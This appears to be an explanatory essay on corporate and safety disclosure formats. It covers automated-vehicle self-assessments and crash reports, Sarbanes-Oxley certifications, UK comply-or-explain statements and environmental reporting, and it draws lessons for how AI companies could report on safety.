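On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

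Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's own software waited one second before braking hard in an emergency, partly to give the human operator time to take over, but the operator was distracted.

A company could have written fluently about all 12 of NHTSA's topics without revealing any of this. The guidance had no specific question about whether the factory-fitted brakes were on, and it only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the person behind the wheel was "reasonable and appropriate".

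As part of its investigation, NTSB counted 16 companies with self-assessments, compared with 62 that had permits to test in California, and found that the reports varied considerably in topics and detail. The following year, Ensar Becic, an NTSB project manager, described some reports as "quite detailed and technical" and others as "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. By then, 23 of the 66 companies with California permits had published a self-assessment.

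The NTSB concludes in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that many of the reports lack meaningful safety or technical information. This is the overall judgement of experienced investigators, less systematic than the scoring of the White House promises. But the investigators had just examined one company's testing in detail, so they knew what a useful report might have contained.

NTSB blamed the uneven reports on voluntary participation, thin guidance, and the lack of any review of the submissions. NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, evaluate the reports continually, and determine whether companies had adequate safeguards, including ways to monitor their operators' attention.

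These recommendations would have made the reports mandatory and subject to evaluation, but they would not have changed the format, so a company could still have submitted a marketing brochure. Evaluation would probably have improved the content more than the mandate, because NHTSA would have needed specific facts before it could approve a company's plan. NTSB also argued that states could have used NHTSA's conclusions when deciding whether to allow tests.

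NHTSA (2020) declined, saying it knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate such information and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It said it would reconsider when there was more agreement. NTSB classified the response as unacceptable.

NHTSA's concern about evaluation was reasonable. Motional's report shows how hard it is to prove that a car is safe, and a regulator that approved a bad testing plan could give the public false confidence. But NHTSA could have collected useful facts without agreeing on a passing standard. A company knows how many miles it has driven, how often its operators have intervened, whether it has disabled any safety systems and what results it requires before a release. If NHTSA had published those facts, outsiders could have begun debating what counts as safe enough.

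The dispute resurfaced when NHTSA sought to renew the scheme. The agency received three comments in its first round of consultation, one of them about vehicle lighting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, welcomed the renewal but wanted companies to describe how and where they would publish data on their crashes and miles driven. Independent researchers could then "validate or contradict" the companies' safety claims. NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said simply extending the scheme was "insufficient" and repeated the board's recommendations.

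NHTSA answered that the renewal covered only what the 2017 guidance recommended, and that changing the guidance was outside the renewal's scope. That may have been procedurally correct, but NHTSA had planned in 2017 to update the guidance regularly, and the reporting topics were still the same in 2025.

### Crash reports in fixed fields

NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under a legal order called the Standing General Order. These reports use fixed fields, and companies must file them for significant crashes regardless of fault. For example, Waymo must report such a crash even if its car was standing still.

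Outsiders have learned a lot from these reports. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* (2025) counts roughly 60 Waymo crashes since 2020 that caused an injury or triggered an airbag, over more than 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.2 per million miles. The article compares that distance to about 70 lifetimes of human driving and concludes that people would probably have had many more serious crashes. Its author also read through months of individual reports to see what had happened. No one could have done a similar analysis with the figures in Waymo's 2020 account of its software testing.

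The comparison requires the mileage, which the insurers' institute wanted every company to publish. Sixty crashes over five million miles would be a rate ten times as high. Without mileage, a company that rarely drives may look safer than one that runs a large and careful service. The kind of driving also matters, because city streets and motorways have different crash rates.

Waymo fills this gap voluntarily on its Safety Impact page, where it compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. Readers can download its mileage by area and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, which lets them find the same crashes in the federal data. Waymo (2025) disclosed in its release notes that a column about reported injuries in an earlier file contained an error, so readers who had used the file could correct their work. AI companies have often been less open about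 changes to their safety frameworks.

Waymo's comparison of its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers is the most useful voluntary disclosure about automated vehicles so far, but Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses the human benchmarks itself. It also has a reason to publish, since it reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes. A company with a worse record might prefer to publish only promotional material. If only companies with good records volunteer their mileage, outsiders can't work out how safe the industry is as a whole.

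AI incident reports would need a similar figure for how much people use a model. Ten serious incidents in a million conversations would be far more worrying than ten in a billion. Even with that figure, counting incidents works best for harms that happen fairly often. If nobody had yet attempted a biological attack, incident counts would reveal little about a model's ability to help with one, so outsiders would still need evidence from tests.

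### From safety reports to safety cases

Some vehicle companies now organise their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones and supports those with evidence. In Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), the broad claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The paper explains how Waymo breaks down this claim, sets criteria for accepting different risks and assesses the credibility of the whole case.

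Aurora published the top four levels of claims in its own framework, and it now organises its self-assessments around the same principles. These claims are easier to examine than a general account of a company's approach to safety, because a reader can see what Aurora thinks it has to prove and look for gaps, such as a missing claim about whether human operators are paying attention. But a reader can't tell whether the evidence supports the claims without access to the underlying test results.

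The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would give safety cases a role in federal law. Critics object that companies wouldn't routinely have to file them with the regulator, NHTSA. Outsiders can't use a safety case that stays in a company's files, and even NHTSA might not read it until something had gone wrong. Companies would also have less reason to fix a weak argument if they didn't expect anyone to see it.

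A duty to write a safety case could be useful even if companies didn't routinely file it. Engineers would have to set out their reasoning before a crash, and investigators could compare it with what happened. Uber's testing group had no corporate safety plan when its car killed a woman in Tempe.

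## Do signed certifications and explanations in company reports inform investors?

Listed companies have been making formal statements about themselves for far longer than AI or robotaxi companies, and thousands do so every year. Some of those statements turned out to be false, and researchers could count how many. Two formats have long records: the certifications that American executives sign in fixed wording, and the explanations that British companies write when they depart from a governance code.

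### What American executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer sign a certification with each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving management.

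The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, prescribes the wording of the certification, and executives can't change it. A sound company and a fraudulent one therefore file the same text apart from the names. The certification still makes a specific claim, because it covers one identified report, and a later correction can show that the report was wrong. It is harder to show that the executives' own statement was false, since they vouch only for what they knew.

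Under section 404, companies also report on their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Management has to declare these controls "effective" or "ineffective", as the data company Audit Analytics explains in *SOX 404 Disclosures*. If management finds a material weakness, a flaw that could plausibly let a significant error through, it has to answer "ineffective" and describe the flaw. An "effective" answer comes with hardly any detail.

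Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on their controls. Under the SEC's 2020 rules, a company doesn't need one if outside investors hold less than $75 million of its shares, or if its revenue is below $100 million and those shares are worth less than $700 million. Newly listed companies can be exempt for up to five years.

### Did the first oaths move share prices?

The SEC ordered the first sworn certifications on June 27, 2002, a month before the Act became law. The order covered 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. Their chief executives and chief financial officers had to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or explain under oath why they couldn't. From late July, the SEC listed on its website who had certified. If the oaths gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when companies filed them.

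Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that had to certify by August 14. They found no significant price reaction either when companies certified or when they missed the deadline. More than 95% certified in time, and the rest were already in bankruptcy proceedings or well-publicised accounting trouble, so their failure to certify can't have surprised many investors. In Yeager's *FSU researcher* (2007), a university news story, Haslem explained that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

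Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied only banks and got a different result. She estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of bank shares, then measured the abnormal return, which is how far the shares departed from that pattern around the certifications. All 40 banks in her initial sample certified, and she left out a few when other news affected their shares on the same day.

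| Group | Day | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| All banks in the sample | Own certification | 0.2% to 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Banks that certified by August 9 | Own certification | 0.8% to 1% |
| First two banks to certify | July 31 | 2.2% to 2.45% |
| Banks yet to certify | July 31 | 0.45% to 0.75% |
| All banks in the sample | July 31 and own certification combined | About 0.85% to 1% |
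| The next 25 largest banks, outside the order | The same days | Nothing significant |

Hirtle's explanation is that investors were unsure whether banks would certify. When the first two did on July 31, investors guessed that the rest would follow, so the later certifications were no longer news. The 25 banks not covered by the order are a useful check, because good news for banking in general should have raised their share prices too.

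An oath might matter more at a bank because much of a bank's money is in loans to businesses that outsiders know little about, and its trading positions can change completely between quarterly reports. In Hirtle's sample, the reaction was larger at banks with more of these hard-to-judge assets and at banks whose credit ratings differed between agencies. But the Federal Reserve already reviewed banks' accounts and spot-checked the underlying information, which should have made their certifications less newsworthy than other companies'.

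The two findings are compatible, since a 1% gain at 40 banks could easily disappear in an average of 688 companies. But Hirtle's result depends heavily on a few banks and a single day in July. Studies that looked beyond banks had mixed results. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) found positive abnormal returns on average for companies that certified. *Taking the Oath* (Griffin and Lont, 2005) found that share prices became more volatile around certification, but found no significant gain.

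If bank investors learned anything, it was that a particular executive was willing to swear to the text when the alternative was a public explanation, since the text itself was the same for every bank. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, found that the market's reaction depended on the chief executive who signed, including how many shares he or she owned and whether he or she had links to an earlier restatement (a formal correction of published accounts).

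Investors also learn more from a signature when companies can decline to give one. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (Vermeer, 2014) found that companies whose executives voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings through accounting choices. Certification may not have made those companies more honest, because honest executives may have been more willing to sign, but it would still have helped investors choose between companies. Once every company has to sign every quarter, investors can no longer use the signature to tell them apart.

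### Checking the answer against what happened later

Share prices show whether investors learned anything from an attestation, but not whether it was true. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) tested whether section 404 reports were true. They took companies that had restated their accounts and could be identified as having had weak controls when they made the original errors, then checked the controls reports filed with the original accounts.

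Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had declared their controls effective, and the share reporting a weakness fell over the years. Auditors were supposed to catch these weaknesses, but in most cases they also missed them or failed to report them.

The 32.4% comes from companies that later restated, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of all controls reports are false. Suppose 1,000 companies declare their controls effective and 990 are right. If the other ten later restate, a study of restatements will include those ten and none of the 990. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their result may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement, but it does apply to the cases where investors most needed a warning.

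Incentives seem to have affected whether companies reported their weaknesses. Companies that were large, needed to raise money or paid their auditor more for non-audit work were less likely to report them. Companies were more likely to report them if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the management or auditor had recently changed. New managers can blame their predecessors for a weakness, which may make it easier to admit.

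Independent examination probably helps somewhat. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that, among companies that had claimed effective controls, restatement rates were 46% higher where only management had reported than where an auditor had also given an opinion. However, the companies without an auditor's opinion were generally smaller and may have had weaker finance departments anyway.

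Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied what happened to companies that did give a warning. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, they looked at 659 companies that restated between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand, and 314 of the other 525 admitted one when they restated. Of the companies that admitted a weakness at some point, 30% had done so in time to warn investors, close to the figure in the first study.

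After restating, the companies that had given a warning fared no better than those that hadn't, and usually fared worse. They were 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action and 15 to 26% more likely to lose a top executive. The researchers suggest that an earlier warning makes it hard for executives to argue that they didn't know about the problem. An executive who notices a borderline weakness therefore has a reason to call the controls effective and hope that no restatement follows.

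Researchers can rarely run a test like Rice and Weber's on AI companies because it depends on a later event that reveals what was true when the company made its statement. A company that finds a significant error in its accounts has to correct them publicly, and the records of its transactions still exist. AI companies have no established duty to correct a system card when a later test shows the original result was wrong. Most also control access to old versions of their models. If a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer test whether it was below a dangerous threshold at release.

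Harm itself may not show whether a company's claim was accurate either. The theft of a model's weights would cast doubt on a company's claim to have guarded them well, but the company might never notice the theft or might not disclose it. A biological attack might leave no trace of which model had helped, if any had. Rice and Weber also studied many companies that answered one question using a common definition of material weakness, but only a few developers make the most capable models, and they define dangerous capabilities differently.

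The test is more practical when a model's weights are public, because years later researchers can run harder evaluations on the same model or use better methods to draw out its capabilities. They could then compare the results with the developer's original claims, if those claims were precise enough.

### Comply or explain in Britain

Under a "comply or explain" rule, a company may depart from a standard if it says so and gives its reasons. British listed companies follow this rule for the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers matters such as the independence of directors. Each company states in its annual report whether it complied with all the code's provisions and, if not, which ones it departed from and why. This format gives companies an obvious place to admit a shortfall, unlike the free-form safety reports for automated vehicles.

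Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, read the reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They recorded whether each company complied each year with each of eight provisions of the code then in force. Companies complied in 84.7% of the 10,288 observations. The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% in 2004.

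Companies gave no reason for about 17% of their departures from the code, even though it required one. The researchers classified the explanations for the other departures as specific or general by checking for verifiable details about the company's circumstances. They didn't judge whether the reasons were good for the business.

Some companies explain a departure from recommended practice in words that any company could use about any departure. Reuters said in 1999 that it had not named a senior independent director, someone other than the chairman to whom people can take concerns, because it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present". Rentokil Initial wrote in 1998 that giving its directors contracts with long notice periods was "in the best interests of the company".

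BBA had not named a senior independent director in 1998 either, but it explained that three new non-executive directors had joined "within the last 12 months" and that the board needed time to settle. A reader can check when the directors joined. The explanation also implies a time limit, since it would be much less convincing if BBA repeated it three years later.

GlaxoSmithKline gave an even more detailed explanation for its directors' longer notice periods. It stated the exact terms and argued that they helped protect its intellectual property. The researchers counted this as a good explanation, but a shareholder could verify only the terms, not whether shorter contracts would have put any secrets at risk.

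Arcot and colleagues report that, for a typical provision, the company complies in about 90 of every 100 cases, departs without explanation in two, gives an unconvincing explanation in six and gives a genuine one in two. Explanations were best for the provision on the senior independent director, where companies gave specific reasons for more than 40% of departures. Companies also gave a greater variety of reasons there, which the researchers take as a sign that they were describing their own circumstances.

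Most companies kept the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. The researchers found almost no cases in which a company replaced a vague explanation with a better one, so shareholders were probably putting little pressure on companies to improve them. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and explained this badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently didn't object while the company was doing well. They began to press for changes only after it took over a rival, Safeway, and issued a series of profit warnings. Morrisons appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

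Shareholders may have overlooked useful information in companies' explanations. Shares in companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies that gave general explanations or none. The difference was over 12% after the researchers adjusted for company size and for share price relative to the value of the company's assets. Compliance alone made no significant difference to returns. The study period was short and included a stock market crash, and the researchers didn't adjust for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the 12% figure is probably not a dependable guide for investing. But it does suggest that a vague explanation was itself a warning sign, and investors could have read these explanations for free.

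### The latest reports and a new declaration

Vague explanations have persisted. An earlier review by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the UK Corporate Governance Code, found many examples of boilerplate, according to The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed*. In *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published in November, the FRC still calls the quality of explanations inconsistent, though some companies explained the risks of their approach, what they were doing about them and whether the arrangement was temporary.

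Of the 100 companies in the latest sample, 39 departed from at least one provision, compared with 25 the year before. The two reviews aren't directly comparable, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become more willing to admit departures. The new review judged companies against the 2024 version of the code, whereas the previous one used the 2018 version, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2025). The FRC also assessed smaller listed companies separately for the first time, and these departed from the code slightly more often.

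The FRC found that companies too often reported what their boards had reviewed, discussed or decided without saying what changed as a result. Many AI safety frameworks have the same problem, because a committee meeting is easier to report than its effect on a model's release. The FRC also found that the best reports weren't necessarily the longest.

The 2024 code adds a statement that resembles the American controls report. Under Provision 29, the board declares whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, explains how it reviewed them, and describes any that weren't working.

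| | US controls report | UK controls declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Controls covered | Those over financial reporting | All those the board considers material, which may include cyber security |
| Auditor's opinion | Compulsory for larger companies | Not compulsory |
| Can a company decline? | No | Yes, if it explains why |

The FRC (2025) confirmed that the provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first compulsory declarations will appear in reports published in 2027. So far, companies have mostly reported on their preparations, which 92 of the 100 companies in the latest sample mentioned.

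The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, a guide to how the declaration applies to cyber security, suggests that outsiders will learn little about a company's technical controls. Companies had worried about giving attackers useful information and about the consequences of a breach after they had declared their controls effective. The FRC replied that the declaration shouldn't contain details of technical controls and doesn't guarantee security. It covers how the board checked the controls and what it concluded about their effectiveness on a single day.

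This is sensible advice for security, but it leaves outsiders with a claim that is very hard to contradict. If a company declares its controls effective on 31 December and criminals shut down its systems on 2 January, the board can reply that the controls were effective two days earlier, or that even effective controls can't stop every attack. In the FRC's words, "point-in-time assurance does not imply enduring protection". An AI company that declared its model weights secure could give the same reply after a theft. Investors would need to know at least which controls the board tested and what would have counted as a failure, and a company could probably tell them that without helping an attacker.

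### Does signing change what companies do?

A signature might be worthwhile even if outsiders learn nothing from it. A chief executive who has to swear to the accounts may ask the finance director for proof, and the finance director may then ask the head of each division. Hirtle suggests that banks may have tightened their procedures in this way, leaving managers less room to manipulate reported earnings. She found some preliminary support for a lasting effect, since analysts' forecasts of the certifying banks' earnings varied less over the following year. But American companies faced many other changes that year, including the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

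The preparations for Provision 29 also fit this argument. Boards have had to decide which controls are material and how to tell whether those controls work, a year or more before they have to declare anything. Some will surely have found gaps. A similar exercise could be valuable at an AI company. An executive who had to vouch for the security of the model weights might discover, for instance, that nobody had a complete list of who could copy them.

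Rice and Weber's results are a reason not to rely on a company's declaration that its controls are effective. All the companies in their study had gone through the section 404 process and had weaknesses serious enough to contribute to false accounts, yet most had declared their controls effective. The process may have prevented errors at other companies, which a study of restatements can't show. But an outsider couldn't tell from the word "effective" whether a company had fixed its problems or hadn't looked very hard for them.

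Signing up to stricter rules can also reduce the pressure on a company after something goes wrong. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from a key part of Sarbanes-Oxley. The exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive after announcing a restatement. The researchers argue that meeting the full rules makes a company look legitimate, so investors and others demand less of it after misconduct. An AI company with a signed safety attestation might likewise face less pressure after an accident, even if its staff had never changed how they worked.

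## Do environmental figures in fixed fields prevent selective reporting?

When a board calls its controls "effective", outsiders have no number to check. Environmental reports often contain numbers, such as pounds of a chemical or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and other people sometimes keep records of the same pollution. Researchers have used those records to check both signed pledges and reported figures.

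### A pledge compared with pollution data

American chemical companies founded the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Each year, every company sent the association a self-assessment of its progress, which its chief executive signed and nobody outside the company had to verify.

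*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes covered companies' practices, not how much they polluted. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

To see whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which US plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each plant, they predicted emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its reported emissions were above or below the prediction. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

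Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. They improved no faster afterwards, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was not significant in models that compared each company with itself over time, but those models could estimate an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

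A member could still have truthfully advertised a large improvement, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

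The association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox conclude that such programmes may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. Their study can't isolate the effect of having no penalties, though, because Responsible Care also lacked pollution targets and outside verification.

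The results prompted the industry to overhaul the programme, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The problem had come to light through plant-by-plant figures that companies had to file for another purpose, not through the chief executives' signatures.

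### The UN Global Compact's change of format

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary programme for companies in any industry. Its members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report their progress each year. In 2023, a questionnaire replaced free-form reports as the standard format. Chief executives also electronically sign a statement of continued support, which the UN Global Compact's *The enhanced Communication on Progress* describes as a standardised template. The statement is therefore a yes/no attestation attached to a more detailed form.

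The change was gradual. The UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress* (2023), a guide to that year's temporary filing system, called the questionnaire "strongly preferred" but let companies upload a sustainability report instead, an option they also had in 2024. This makes the new format's effect hard to measure. Companies that already had a long report would have been more likely to upload it, so a comparison of the two groups would partly reflect which companies chose each format.

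All business members of the UN Global Compact must complete its *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* for 2026. The questionnaire covers governance and the four subjects of the Compact's principles. The UN Global Compact publishes the answers without scoring or ranking them, and disclaims responsibility for their accuracy in *The Communication on Progress*.

The UN Global Compact can remove a company that doesn't file for "failure to communicate", and it publishes the names of companies it removes. Members therefore have a strong reason to submit something but much less reason to submit an unflattering figure, since the penalty is for not filing and nobody routinely checks the answers.

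### A greenhouse gas registry with a choice of boundary

A US Department of Energy registry collected actual quantities. Congress called for it in 1992, and the department set it up two years later so that companies could voluntarily record their greenhouse gas emissions and the reductions they had achieved. Companies' reasons for taking part included publicity, better relations with regulators and possible credit for early cuts under a future climate law.

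Under the original rules, companies could choose which gases to report and whether to cover the whole company or "just a single activity" (Department of Energy, *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, 2006). The department had kept the rules flexible to attract as many participants as possible. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had reported.

The Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2003* lists each project under the same headings, including its location and type. For example, the chip maker Advanced Micro Devices replaced a chiller and adjusted the temperature in its electrical rooms, and A&N Electric Cooperative installed high-efficiency transformers. These projects probably saved energy, but a list of them doesn't show whether a company's total emissions went up or down.

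The difference can be large. Suppose an electricity company has a coal plant that emits 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a gas plant that emits 300,000. It upgrades the coal plant, cutting its emissions to 450,000 tonnes, and opens a second gas plant that emits 200,000, instead of a coal plant it had considered that would have emitted 400,000. The company's total emissions rise from 800,000 to 950,000 tonnes, while its output grows from 1.2 million to 1.6 million megawatt-hours.

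| What the company chooses to report (invented figures) | Result |
|---|---|
| Emissions of the whole company | Up 150,000 tonnes |
| The coal plant upgrade alone | Down 50,000 tonnes |
| The upgrade, plus the emissions avoided by not building the coal plant | Down 250,000 tonnes |
| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Down 11% |

All four results are arithmetically correct. The company in the example could report a reduction of 250,000 tonnes without entering a false number, even though its carbon dioxide emissions had risen. The registry's original rules let companies choose any of these approaches, including comparison with a hypothetical baseline such as the unbuilt coal plant.

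In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) found much the same pattern among real electric utilities. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. Participation had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity (emissions relative to output) changed over time. Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, and companies were less likely to participate where environmental groups were more active.

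Reporting by project is reasonable in one respect, because a utility can't easily control how much electricity its customers want but can control how efficiently it generates power. If demand rises by a third and emissions rise by less, its engineers may have done good work. But readers will probably take "reduced emissions by 50,000 tonnes" to mean that the company now emits less. If the form required company-wide emissions and electricity output beside each project, companies could take credit for efficiency upgrades without hiding an increase in total emissions. Crash counts for automated vehicles similarly need to be reported with mileage.

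### Overstatement and understatement

In a follow-up, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2014) compared the claimed and actual reductions of each of 54 utilities between 1995 and 2003. They could do this because utilities also report the fuel they burn to the federal energy regulator. A company officer and an independent accountant must both certify that report, and the officer and the company can face significant penalties. The registry had none of these safeguards.

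Power plants weren't capturing their carbon at the time, so the carbon in the fuel ended up in the air. For the same amount of heat, natural gas contains a little over half as much carbon as coal. Kim and Lyon multiplied the amount of each fuel by its carbon content, then by 3.7 to convert the weight of carbon to that of carbon dioxide. This gave an estimate of each company's total emissions that didn't depend on the company's choice of projects or baseline.

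They then calculated the gap by subtracting the actual reduction from the reported one and dividing the result by the reported one. A company that reported a cut of 100 tonnes but achieved only 80 would have a gap of 20%. If its emissions had instead risen by 50 tonnes, the gap would be 150%. A company that reported a cut of 100 tonnes but achieved 130 would have a gap of minus 30%.

Many companies reported their reductions fairly accurately. Many others overstated them, but many also understated them, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwash". They attribute the difference to companies wanting to impress different people. Growing utilities, which often needed permits for new or altered plants, were more likely to overstate. Understatement was more common after states opened their electricity markets to competition, when utilities had more reason to worry that investors would see environmental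 spending as a waste of money.

Part of the gap may come from the baseline, since a company could honestly report savings against what it would otherwise have emitted. But that wouldn't easily explain why the gap varied with outside scrutiny. In Kim and Lyon's model, growth led to much less overstatement in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. At average membership, the effect of growth was about a third of what the model predicted for a state with no members.

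The Department of Energy tried to set the reporting boundary in 2006. Companies could still report single projects, but a large emitter that wanted to "register" a reduction had to provide company-wide data and show that the company as a whole had cut its emissions. Some commenters wanted every participant to get the same recognition. The department refused, because large emitters would then have had little reason to do the more expensive work. This was a sensible compromise, since small companies could still take part cheaply and readers could tell the stronger claims from the weaker ones. The department encouraged outside verification but did not require it.

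There was little time to test the new rules, because the programme lost funding and has been suspended since 2011. In 2025 the department proposed to rescind the requirements on reporting, certification, verification and its own reviews. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, submitted on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lewis describes the 2006 rules as an accounting framework for awarding credits under a future system of tradable emission permits.

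### Toxic releases checked against the air

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care with other companies, but plants supply the inventory's figures themselves. The inventory's reporting boundary is much tighter than the greenhouse gas registry's, because each plant reports its releases of particular chemicals, in pounds, every year. A plant can't offset one chemical with a project involving another, but it can still report the wrong amount.

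*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the US Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors and found that large drops in reported emissions didn't always come with similar drops in the readings. Plants had no control over the monitors, so the comparison could reveal errors that looked normal on the form.

The quantities compared were closely related but not identical. A plant reports pounds released over a year, while a monitor measures how much of the chemical is in the air at one place. Wind, traffic and other factories also affect the reading. The method is therefore better at showing that reports as a group are unreliable than at identifying a particular plant that misreports.

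De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large collections of figures that range from very small to very large, lower first digits are more common than higher ones. Under this pattern, known as Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. People who guess or invent numbers often fail to reproduce this pattern.

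Where the monitor readings followed this kind of declining pattern, the reported releases should have too, but those for lead and nitric acid didn't. De Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. Nobody can tell from the digits alone whether a plant lied deliberately or made a lazy estimate, for example because a manager copied last year's figure and rounded it.

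Passing the digit test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases from 7,684 sites followed the expected pattern, and concluded that the data were valid. That conclusion is too strong, because if every plant reported half of what it released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law. Multiplying all the numbers by the same amount doesn't change the pattern. An air monitor might reveal that kind of understatement. Adding up all of a site's chemicals could also hide a problem with one of them, such as lead.

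Reporting can improve without a greater threat of punishment. In 2001 a new federal rule changed how the Environmental Protection Agency oversaw lead emissions. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used digit tests to compare reports from before and after the change and found significantly better accuracy afterward. This surprised them, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalties for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule led companies to invest in better ways of tracking lead, and that the public had become more aware of its dangers. If they are right, some of the earlier errors came from companies that tracked their own emissions poorly.

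### What a CDP score measures

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that collects environmental information from companies for investors and customers. Its questionnaire combines yes/no and multiple-choice questions, written answers and tables of emissions. CDP scores the answers, with A as the highest grade.

Companies can answer a questionnaire without disclosing the important figures. In *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, Stanny (2013) studied S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2008 and recorded separately whether each one answered the questionnaire, gave its emissions and explained how it had calculated them. All three became more common, but many companies answered without giving an amount or a method. Counting respondents would therefore have overstated how open the companies were. The results fit the theory that companies disclose as little as they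 can get away with.

CDP's scores also combine credit for complete answers, board oversight, targets and plans with credit for results. A company that manages its emissions carefully may therefore score well even if it emits more every year because it is growing. Investors might want to know about both, but they can't work out the emissions trend from a single letter grade.

Researchers testing whether better scores go with lower emissions would ideally use emissions data that the companies hadn't supplied to CDP. Kim and Lyon had such data for American utilities because of the fuel reports. For a bank or a clothing company, most emissions occur at other businesses, and often the only company-wide total is the company's own estimate. Comparing CDP scores with the emissions reported to CDP could show whether the answers were consistent, but the scores and the emissions figures might be wrong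 in the same way.

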